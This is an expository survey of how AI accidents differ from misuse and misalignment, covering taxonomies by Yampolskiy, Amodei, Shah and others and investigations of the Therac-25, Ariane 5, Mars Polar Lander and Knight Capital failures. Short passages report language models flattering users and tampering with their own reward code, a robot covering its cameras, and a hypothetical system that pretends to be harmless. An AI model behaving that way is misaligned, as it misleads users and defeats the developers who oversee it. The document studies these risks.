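# Software bugs and module interactions as a source of AI accidents, compared with deliberate misuse

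## What counts as an accident, and where the distinction from misuse comes from

An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes or helps to cause without anyone involved intending it. Researchers usually distinguish accidents from misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, and from misalignment, in which the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. They separate the three mainly because the remedies differ. Developers can test a system for mistakes, for example, but testing does little to stop a criminal from using a system that works. The boundaries between the categories have shifted several times since 2015, and people who work on AI safety still disagree about whether "accident" is a good word.

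*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) lists dozens of real failures, including an Amazon Alexa device that recorded a private conversation and sent it to a random contact, which it classes as accidental. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, includes scammers who use generative AI to impersonate someone on the phone among publicly known cases of misuse. As an example of misalignment, it cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models in settings where the models could earn a higher reward (the score that training pushes a model to raise) by telling users what they wanted to hear. Occasionally the models went on to tamper with their own code to change the rule that computes the reward, although no developer wanted this and no criminal was involved.

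### From a mistake to harm

A programming mistake usually does no immediate damage, but it leaves a bug in the code, the configuration or the data. When the program reaches the bug, the system enters a wrong state, such as a variable holding the wrong number or a model learning from reversed scores. That state may lead to a visible failure, and the failure may hurt someone. Scott and Yampolskiy distinguish the wrong state from the failure using definitions from Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety. She defines an error as a state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as an event in which a system or component does not perform its expected function for a specified time under specified conditions.

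*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), retells a case that shows every link in the chain except the last. While training the language model GPT-2, researchers at OpenAI accidentally inverted the sign of the reward function. This bug produced a wrong state that built up while the researchers slept, as training pushed the model towards the text that the reward should have discouraged. The resulting failure was fluent but extremely offensive writing, which the researchers noticed only once training had finished. The chain ended there because they caught the failure in the laboratory.

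A latent bug can stay in a system for years with no visible effect until particular conditions trigger it. The chain fits less well when every part meets its specification but the combination is still unsafe (an interaction failure), because there is no single faulty line at the start.

### Sorting dangers by cause

In 2015 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made what he believed was the first systematic attempt to classify the ways in which an AI system could become dangerous. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, crossed the timing (before or after deployment, meaning the point at which people put the system to use) with four kinds of cause. His own grid holds only letters that refer to later paragraphs. With their contents filled in, it looks like this:

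| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Sabotage by an insider; hackers who alter the source code; deliberately unsafe training data; military and criminal designs | Bugs in the source code; badly weighted objectives; goals at odds with human values | A complete AI from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A self-improving system that abandons its built-in rules as it grows |
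| After deployment | Hackers who modify the system; people who lie to it or give it harmful orders | Undetected bugs; misheard or careless commands; conflicting orders | A cosmic ray or manufacturing defect that flips a bit in the hardware | A very capable system that only pretends to be harmless; modules that fight over sub-goals |

In the mistakes column, Yampolskiy's pre-deployment entries include simple bugs, wrong weights in the fitness function (the formula that scores how well a system is doing), and goals that disregard human safety. Some entries are stranger, such as uploading the brain of an unvetted person as the base for an AI. He also lists the failure to build a system that cooperates with its maintainers, which makes all the other mistakes harder to repair. The post-deployment entries include undiscovered bugs, problems between software and hardware, speech recognition errors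 that turn "recognize speech" into "wreck a nice beach", and foolish orders from the user.

Whether a fault counts as an accident or as misuse depends on who caused it, and the same fault can be either. Yampolskiy's example of sabotage after deployment is a hacker who flips a sign in the fitness function, so that a system for curing cancer tries to maximise the number of cases. OpenAI's GPT-2 bug was also a flipped sign. An engineer who found a wrong sign in a program could not tell from the code alone whether a careless colleague or an intruder had put it there.

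Yampolskiy thought the deliberate cases mattered most, because someone who builds a dangerous AI on purpose can include every other kind of unsafe module. That seems right about the worst a designer could do, but it is no reason to think such designers are common.

He classifies conflicts between modules under "independently" rather than "by mistake", and he credits the idea to Alexey Turchin. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger develop it further by imagining how a single AI that controls the world might break down. The number of its possible internal states would grow combinatorially with its complexity, making testing difficult and later intractable. Its bugs might come from interactions between its parts rather than from coding errors. They describe "sleeping" bugs, which the first programmers create by accident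 and which appear only at a very late stage. They also suggest that conflicting sub-goals could turn into conflicting subagents that fight for resources.

This is speculation about a machine that does not exist, and Turchin and Denkenberger consider its breakdown unlikely. But their argument about testing applies to any program with enough interacting parts, superintelligent or not, because such a program has more states than its makers can test.

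### Accidents against misuse, and what the pair leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the next influential treatment, defined accidents broadly as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design of real AI systems. It named three sources of such behaviour: a wrong objective function (the formula that the system tries to maximise), carelessness about the learning process, and other implementation errors. Its running example is an office cleaning robot. If the robot's designers reward it only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in the way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may cover its own cameras. Even with the right objective, it may go wrong because checking with a human often is impractical or because its training data were poor.

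So in 2016 the term "accident" covered much of what researchers now call misalignment. Ordinary bugs also fit the definition, but none of the five research problems Amodei and colleagues set out is about plain coding errors. The five are side effects, reward hacking, oversight at scale, safe exploration, and inputs unlike the training data.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had become the prevailing approach. They described misuse as the unethical use of AI, most clearly when the user is malicious, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. They thought the division useful but too narrow, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. People who focus on misuse look to change a malicious person's motives or access, while those who focus on accidents look for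 a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that changing any one person's behavior would often leave the risk about the same, because it comes from the incentives everyone faces. They called this structural risk and compared it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

Their best case is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, and it is worth comparing what different classifiers did with it:

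- Turchin and Denkenberger blame human error, since the safety driver was not watching the road. They accept that accidents typically combine errors at several levels, from missing regulation down to the operator, but think that most have one main contributor. For this crash they recommend better recognition of pedestrians.
- Scott and Yampolskiy write that the car dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm, because too many reactions to real false alarms had made the ride jerky. They class the failure as negligent.
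- Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off. They feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

If Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right, better pedestrian recognition would have helped little while the brake was off. The crash was an accident in the broad sense, because nobody wanted a death. But the engineers chose to leave the brake off, partly because of competitive pressure.

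### The dispute over the word

Cases like this one led the AI researcher David Krueger to criticize the terminology in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). The post is about existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning threats to humanity's survival. Krueger expects developers to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, as he would expect with any technology whose harms fall largely on outsiders. He argues that calling the result an accident makes a painfully obvious risk sound unpredictable and absolves the people who neglected it, while calling it misuse wrongly suggests that they set out to do harm. He wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He later clarified that he objected mainly to using the two words as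 a dichotomy.

Several readers replied that "accident" does not mean this to them. John Wentworth associates the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which he thinks is how industrial accidents usually happen. Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" is the word that suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers only need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

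Steven Byrnes objected most strongly, noting that an American presidential commission investigated "the Accident at Three Mile Island" and still assigned plenty of blame. He also wanted to keep the distinction because newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone tend to assume that somebody will order it to, and he needed a short way to say that he meant a catastrophe that the people who switched the system on did not want. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident. Rob Bensinger doubted that a harsher label would help, because a researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" and does not feel reckless will conclude that the warning is for someone else.

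Byrnes and Wentworth have the stronger case about how engineers use the word "accident". Leveson, whom Scott and Yampolskiy quote, defines an accident as undesired and unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected". But usage varies. Scott and Yampolskiy deliberately depart from her definition and keep "accidental" for failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. They call a failure negligent if people could have foreseen it, and perhaps should have, intentional if somebody caused it deliberately but without malice, and malicious if somebody started it in order to do damage. In the comments under Krueger's post, Olivier Coutu told Byrnes that the word "accident" is falling out of favour in road safety.

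The objection to the dichotomy still holds, and Byrnes accepted it. His example was a war in which both sides use AI systems as intended and the fighting kills everyone, which he would call neither an accident nor misuse. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, made the related point in 2025 that intent is a spectrum that includes negligence and recklessness. A negligent engineer fails to see a danger they should have seen, while a reckless one sees it and goes ahead. Neither wants to hurt anyone, but it would be odd to consider them as blameless as someone who had no reason to expect the danger.

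### Why Google DeepMind gives mistakes less attention

Rohin Shah returned to the subject two years later as first author of the Google DeepMind paper, with Allan Dafoe as a co-author. Shah and colleagues divide the risks into four areas, none of which is called "accident". In misuse, a user intentionally has the system cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing that it would. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

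Shah and colleagues say that a system "knows" its output is harmful if it could in principle predict the reason for that output, which means the reason must be present in the system or its training process. A flawed reward function and flawed training data both count as such reasons. If a chatbot tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral, that is only a mistake, provided that nobody told the chatbot about the funeral. By this rule, a model that learned from a reversed reward sign would be misaligned, even though a human reversed the sign by accident. Grey and Segerie cite Shah and colleagues for their own account of accidents, yet their leading AI example of an accident is the GPT-2 bug.

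Shah and colleagues at DeepMind leave mistakes out of scope after a short discussion. They argue that mistakes involve no adversary, so standard safety engineering should work about as well as it does against human mistakes. They believe it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they acknowledge that "severe harm", by which they mean significant harm to humanity, is a very high bar. Where misuse is plausible, defenders already have to plan for hostile attackers, and those defences should also stop mistakes. Mistakes also come from a lack of ability or information, so more capable systems should make fewer of them. They allow two exceptions. An AI that does scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without realising it, and military rivals might deploy AI in extreme situations because they fear falling behind.

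The reasoning is plausible, but as Shah and colleagues say, it holds only as long as developers keep applying safety engineering to AI. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, Uber had the safeguard, but its engineers turned it off. The scheme also has a gap. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as a harmful output of an AI system. If a programmer's error in the software around the model gives the model access to files it should never reach, that error does not obviously fit any of the four areas, which they warn are not exhaustive. Defences against attackers would also be of little help if the bug were in the defences themselves.

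Other recent work also gives accidents a secondary place. Grey and Segerie organize their account around misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and treat accidents as a "risk amplifier" that makes all three worse. They reserve the term for cases where developers have good intentions and reasonable safety practices, which is hard to reconcile with their listing inadequate testing as a cause. They put companies that knowingly accept a danger in a separate category, "indifference", and give the example of Ford, which kept producing the Pinto after learning of its exploding fuel tank. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider only the two risks in the title, neither of which obviously covers an ordinary software bug. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

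### Working definitions

Intention and blame are separate questions, so an accident can be somebody's fault. A person who knowingly takes a risk, without wanting the harm, has caused an accident recklessly. Where a bug gives a system an aim that nobody wanted, as a reversed reward can, the bug is the cause and misalignment the result. Someone who deliberately exploits a bug commits misuse, even though the bug began as an honest mistake. From here on the terms have these meanings:

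- Bug: a mistake in code, configuration or data that can make a system behave otherwise than its developers meant.
- Latent bug: a bug that does nothing visible until particular conditions trigger it.
- Module: a part of a system with its own task and its own inputs and outputs.
- Interface: the point where modules exchange data, together with the assumptions that each makes about the other.
- Accident: harm that nobody involved intended.
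- Misuse: harm that a person deliberately brings about with an AI system.
- Misalignment: a system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend it to have.
- Component failure: an accident cause in which a part does not do what its specification says.
- Interaction failure: an accident cause in which every part meets its specification and the combination is still unsafe.
- Tight coupling: a link between parts so direct that trouble in one spreads before anyone can step in.
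- Common-cause failure: the failure of several safeguards at once for one shared reason.
- Grader: the program or model that scores an AI system's output during training or testing.
- Agent: an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or changing files.

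## What investigations of software accidents found

The best-documented software accidents happened in a radiation therapy machine, a rocket, a Mars lander and a stock-trading system. None of them involved machine learning. People had written the programs line by line, which makes these accidents easier to study than the failure of a trained model. Investigators could usually find the faulty instructions, then ask what the programmers had assumed, why the tests missed the error and why the safeguards failed.

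### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines massively overdosed six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account and is based on publicly available documents. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, and Leveson cautions in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists about how AECL developed the software and controlled its quality.

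The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a target, and a metal flattener spread out the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. The great danger was that the strong beam would fire with the turntable in the wrong position, with nothing to weaken it before it reached the patient. An earlier model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that keep the beam off while the machine is in an unsafe state). AECL decided not to duplicate all of these on the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of which it reused from its older machines.

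On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons. She noticed the mistake and, being experienced, quickly moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen. But the program had treated her entries as complete when the cursor first reached the bottom, and had begun to set the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds. The code that checked for edits during those eight seconds worked only at the start, because one routine cleared a flag too early. The part of the program that positioned the turntable therefore received her correction and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the part that had already set the beam did not, and the beam stayed at X-ray strength. Programmers call this kind of bug a race condition, because the result depends on which of two concurrent tasks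 finishes first.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. The dose display showed far too little radiation because the strong beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it. Operators were used to minor faults that paused treatment and could resume it with one keystroke, so this operator pressed the key and the patient received a second burst. She could neither see nor hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Leveson and Turner report an estimated dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads on an area of about one square centimetre, against a prescribed 180 rads. The patient died five months later.

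AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital put the machine back to work. On 11 April the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, repeated the steps with her until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. The fault appeared only when the data was entered quickly, so a tester who typed slowly would never see it. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL had done little testing of the software separately from the whole machine.

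A different bug caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While an operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly ran a test routine that used a one-byte variable to decide whether to check the turntable's position. Any value other than zero meant "check". The programmer had the routine add one to the variable on every pass instead of setting it to a fixed number. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the variable rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming a light at the patient.

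AECL's first safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out software errors, and when the overdoses began the company looked at the hardware, as Wilfrid Laurier University's *The Therac-25 Incidents* also recounts. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the machines and claimed they were now at least five orders of magnitude safer. The machine in Yakima already had this modification when it injured a woman in December 1985, and nobody acknowledged that a malfunction had caused her injury until after later accidents.

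Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that new groups of students blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers on a Therac-20, sometimes three times a week. After he heard about the accidents in Tyler, he investigated and found that the Therac-20 had the same editing bug as the Therac-25. The students were entering odd combinations of settings, which caused the software to put the machine in an unsafe state. Nobody was hurt because hardware interlocks kept the beam from turning on. AECL could therefore learn very little about the software from the Therac-20's safety record.

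AECL eventually added independent hardware protection to the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner thought this mattered more than fixing either bug, since a program of any complexity will probably contain others. But hardware backups have not become the norm. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, Leveson observes that where engineers still use them, software often controls the backups too.

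### Ariane 5 flight 501, 1996

Reused software also destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. Its two inertial reference systems, which measured the rocket's motion and orientation, ran software developed for Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The two systems had identical hardware and software. One supplied data to the main flight computer while the other ran as a backup.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to a calculation that the rocket did not need. The rocket's inertial reference units have to align themselves before launch. On Ariane 4, the alignment function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could resume the countdown quickly if they held it in its last seconds. Ariane 5 did not benefit from this because it had a different launch sequence, but the engineers kept the function because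 they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

One step of the alignment converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never came near that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The board reconstructed what followed, counting from the start of the main engine's ignition sequence:

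1. About 37 seconds in, the number grew too large and the conversion failed in the backup unit, which shut itself down.
2. Within a further 72 milliseconds the active unit failed in the same way. The flight computer tried to switch to the backup and found it already off.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data about its own failure. The flight computer processed these as real flight data and swung the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
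4. At about 39 seconds the rocket was flying at an angle of more than 20 degrees to the oncoming air. The force tore the boosters from the main stage, and this triggered the self-destruct system, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres.

The programmers had identified seven variables whose conversion could cause an error of this kind, and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent of its capacity, and because they believed that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep those values small. They were right about Ariane 4. But the code did not explain their reasoning, and the board thought the volume of documents had effectively hidden it from outside reviewers.

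The fault lay at the interface between the rocket and the reused module, which relied on a false assumption about the rocket. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial units, so a test against that specification could not have found the fault. Tests of the whole system could have found it, but in most of them the engineers used a simulator in place of the real inertial units. After the accident, engineers ran the real software with the trajectory from the flight and reproduced the failure.

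The backup unit did not help because it ran the same program as the first. A second unit helps if a component in the first breaks at random, but two copies of the same program will fail together when they receive the same input. This was a typical common-cause failure. The European Space Agency's public summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), describes the two failures as simultaneous. The specification made things worse by requiring a unit to stop its processor after any such error, which is sensible if the error comes from broken hardware and a working backup is available. The board criticised this focus on random hardware faults and recommended that engineers presume software faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct.

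It is hard to say which part was broken. The unprotected conversion looks like an ordinary bug, but the module did what its specification required, including shutting down, and had worked on Ariane 4 without trouble. A reviewer who checked it against its own documents would have passed it.

### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it was about to enter the Martian atmosphere. The lander was not designed to send data during the descent, so investigators had no record of what happened. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, judged in its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the lander had most probably failed because it switched off its engines too early.

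Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that registered contact with the ground. The software read the sensors a hundred times a second, counted two consecutive positive readings as a touchdown, and would then shut down the engines. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. Tests on similar hardware showed that the jolt of unfolding commonly made a sensor give a false signal, which could last long enough for two readings.

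The software was not supposed to act on the touchdown sensors until the lander was 40 metres from the ground, but it read them throughout the descent and stored the result. If the sensors gave a false signal at 1,500 metres, the software would still have had it stored at 40 metres. It would then have cut the engines, and the lander would have fallen the rest of the way. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* put the speed of impact at about 50 miles per hour.

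The software had a safeguard against bad sensors. At 40 metres it checked whether any sensor was already indicating contact, and if so it ignored that sensor as defective. But the legs had stopped moving long before then, and all three sensors were reading correctly. The check therefore found no defect, and the old false reading stayed in memory.

No part had malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Some engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, and the system-level requirements said that the software must not use the sensor data until the lander was near the ground. The more detailed requirements for the flight software did not mention the false signals, so its designers did nothing to clear them. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) blames a missing line of code in its headline, which is fair in a way, because a single line that reset the stored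 value would have saved the mission if the board was right. But a programmer who had only the software requirements had no reason to write that line. The software met its own requirements but violated the system requirements. Whether such a case counts as a component failure or an interaction failure usually depends on which document the investigator treats as the specification.

Testing nearly found the problem. The team ran a test in which the legs unfolded, but someone had wired the touchdown sensors wrongly, so the software received no false signal. After correcting the wiring, the team repeated the touchdown part of the test but not the unfolding.

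All this remains an inference. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the investigators found the evidence for an early shutdown compelling, but no flight data corroborated it and they could not rule out other failures. The landing site might have been too rough to survive, a micrometeoroid might have pierced the heat shield, or the parachute might have struck or covered the lander. The tests showed that the software would probably have destroyed the lander if nothing else had done so first.

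### Knight Capital, 2012

Investigators had abundant records in the fourth case, that of Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a program it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, published an account of the events, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

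Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the market. It once had a function called Power Peg, which kept sending child orders until the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares already bought or sold, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was filled, but this latent bug did no harm for seven years because nobody switched the function on.

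In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its developers wrote new code to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once activated it. A flag is a marker in an order that tells the software how to handle that order. The flag would send an order to the new programme on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server that still had the old code. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required it.

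From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received orders with the reused flag, started Power Peg and sent child orders continuously. To fill 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market and traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

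The staff knew that something was wrong but not what. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse. The old code was still on those servers, so the flag now started Power Peg there too. Rolling back to the last working version is common practice, but it is safe only if that version can safely handle the inputs it will now receive, which the old code could not.

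An automatic limit should have stopped the losses. Knight collected its unexplained trades in an account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The tool that displayed the firm's positions raised no alarm, so someone had to watch it. US rules already required brokers to have controls of this kind, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers that they need controls that can halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

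Knight had had a warning in October 2011, when staff left test data in a trading system after a weekend exercise and the firm lost about $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its controls would stop erroneous orders from its other systems. AECL had reacted similarly after the overdose in Hamilton, when it modified a switch.

### Lutz's errors from Voyager and Galileo

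Famous accidents are weak evidence of how common each kind of mistake is. In a 1993 paper, Robyn Lutz, a computer scientist at JPL, studied a much larger sample of 387 software errors that engineers had found during integration and system testing of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. She classed 209 of them (54 per cent) as safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Of these, 87 were on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a post on the computing blog The Morning Paper, summarises the results.

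For each error Lutz asked "why" three times. She first identified the fault in the program, then the human error behind it, and finally the flaw in the development process that had made the human error likely. The safety-related faults fell into four classes:

- Behavioural faults, in which the software did something other than what the requirements asked for. These made up 52 per cent of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo.
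- Operating faults, in which the software lacked a necessary operation, often a check that the data coming into a module were reasonable.
- Conditional faults, nearly always a wrong value for a condition or a limit. Of all the conditional faults, 73 per cent were safety-related, well above the 54 per cent for errors in general.
- Interface faults, in which the software interacted incorrectly with other parts of the system.

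Interface faults, narrowly defined, made up less than half of the safety-related errors on either spacecraft, since they shared the remaining 48 and 53 per cent with operating and conditional faults. Lutz's first recommendation was still to concentrate on the interfaces between the software and the system. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other people, often systems engineers, and seldom from within a team. Nobody had told the programmers how the hardware behaved, or nobody had documented the interface. Something similar happened on the Mars Polar Lander, where people in one part of the project knew about the false signals but the software requirements did not mention them.

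The main cause of the behavioural, operating and conditional faults was that developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type, the requirement was missing. Lutz concluded that safety-related errors tend to begin earlier in development than other errors. They came mostly from inadequate requirements, while other errors came more often from the design phase.

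Other counts had similar results. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (1991) covered about 700 errors in four commercial products for measurement and control, and identified four main mechanisms. Two were misunderstandings of hardware and software interface specifications, and two were misunderstandings of what the system or a module was supposed to do. A spacecraft engineer reports in an article published by NASA (2013) that his team traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of a function or an interface, not to coding errors. Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual because it had plain coding errors, while most computer-related accidents had involved errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions.

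### How far the evidence reaches

These studies agree, but they share some weaknesses. The label on an error depends on how far back the analyst traces it. An analyst could call the Ariane failure an unprotected conversion in the program, or trace it further back to a missing requirement. Lutz's method was designed to trace errors further back, so it was likely to find many causes in requirements and communication. The samples are also old, and all come from software that controls or measures physical equipment.

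Lutz's errors also differ from the four accidents in that testers caught them, so they show which mistakes engineers make and can find before launch. The mistakes that get through testing may be of a different kind. The Therac-25's race condition, which occurred only when the operator typed quickly, suggests that some are. Luck also plays a part, since the Mars Polar Lander test would probably have found the false signal if someone had wired the sensors correctly or repeated the whole test.

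The accidents are also a selected sample. People remember them because the damage was large and someone wrote a detailed report, and nobody kept a comparable record of similar bugs that only tripped a circuit breaker. Four cases cannot show how often reused code fails, or whether backups do more good than harm overall, but they can refute general claims. A long record of safe use did not show that the software was safe, because the Therac-20's interlocks and Ariane 4's slower trajectory had hidden the faults. A second copy of the software also did not protect Ariane 5 from a mistake in the first.

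Hindsight is a further difficulty, because the decisive flag or missing line looks obvious once an investigator has found it, but Knight's staff had 97 emails and did not recognise the problem from them. Some investigations also go deeper than others. Leveson found that several reports on spacecraft accidents blamed the software without examining how its developers had worked. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* similarly argues for detail, and revisits the quantitative studies to explain why a qualitative understanding of accidents also matters.

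For AI systems, the findings apply most directly to the ordinary code around a model, such as the programs that train it, pass it data and carry out its commands. That code has flags, formats and stored values, like Knight's router. The findings apply less well to the model itself. Lutz could compare each program with a written requirement, or with one that should have existed, but nobody writes down line by line what a trained model is supposed to do.

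## Why complex systems fail: the main theories and their dispute

Since the 1980s, sociologists and engineers have disagreed about whether serious accidents in complex technology are preventable. Some believe that certain systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. Others point to organisations that have run such systems for decades with very few accidents. A third group, mostly engineers, thinks the answer depends on how people design and control the system. All three groups wrote mainly about reactors, aircraft and weapons, and their theories only partly fit AI.

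### Perrow's normal accidents

The dispute grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed. Pressure in the reactor rose until a relief valve opened, then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve appeared shut on the control panel because the indicator showed only the command sent to it, not its position. Other readings suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted.

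The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents like this one are inevitable in some systems. He called them normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they happen often. They require both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot understand in time. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary for people who work on patient safety, gives a rough test for each property. A system is complex if no single operator can immediately foresee the results of an action, and tightly coupled if a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time. Many health care organisations are complex by this test, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

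Perrow sorted technologies and organisations into a chart with four quarters. The version in Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article, ranges from nuclear weapons to the post office. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, pick out one example from each quarter:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Rail transport: trouble spreads quickly, but along a path that staff can follow | Nuclear plants: trouble spreads quickly and in ways that nobody planned |
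| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing: a fault on an assembly line does not combine unexpectedly with faults elsewhere | Universities: there are many connections, but if a professor cannot teach, the department can find a replacement |

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, explains that systems that are both tightly coupled and complex create a dilemma about who should be in charge. Small mishaps in a tightly coupled system can quickly become disasters, so a central authority has to control the response. But when parts interact in unplanned ways, only the people on the spot can work out what is happening, and they need the freedom to act. Perrow thought that no organisation could fully provide both central control and local freedom.

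Adding alarms and backups may not help either, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow's example was Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. He also drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who had found that redundant components were both the main defence against common-cause failures and their main source. The political scientist Scott Sagan later described how workers may take less care when they know someone else is checking too, and how managers who feel protected may run the system faster.

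Some safeguards avoid these problems, as the Therac-20's hardware interlocks did by working independently of the software.

### Organisations with few accidents

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. They observed American air traffic controllers, the crews of nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and the staff of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts suggested counting an organisation as highly reliable if, on tens of thousands of occasions, it could have failed catastrophically but did not.

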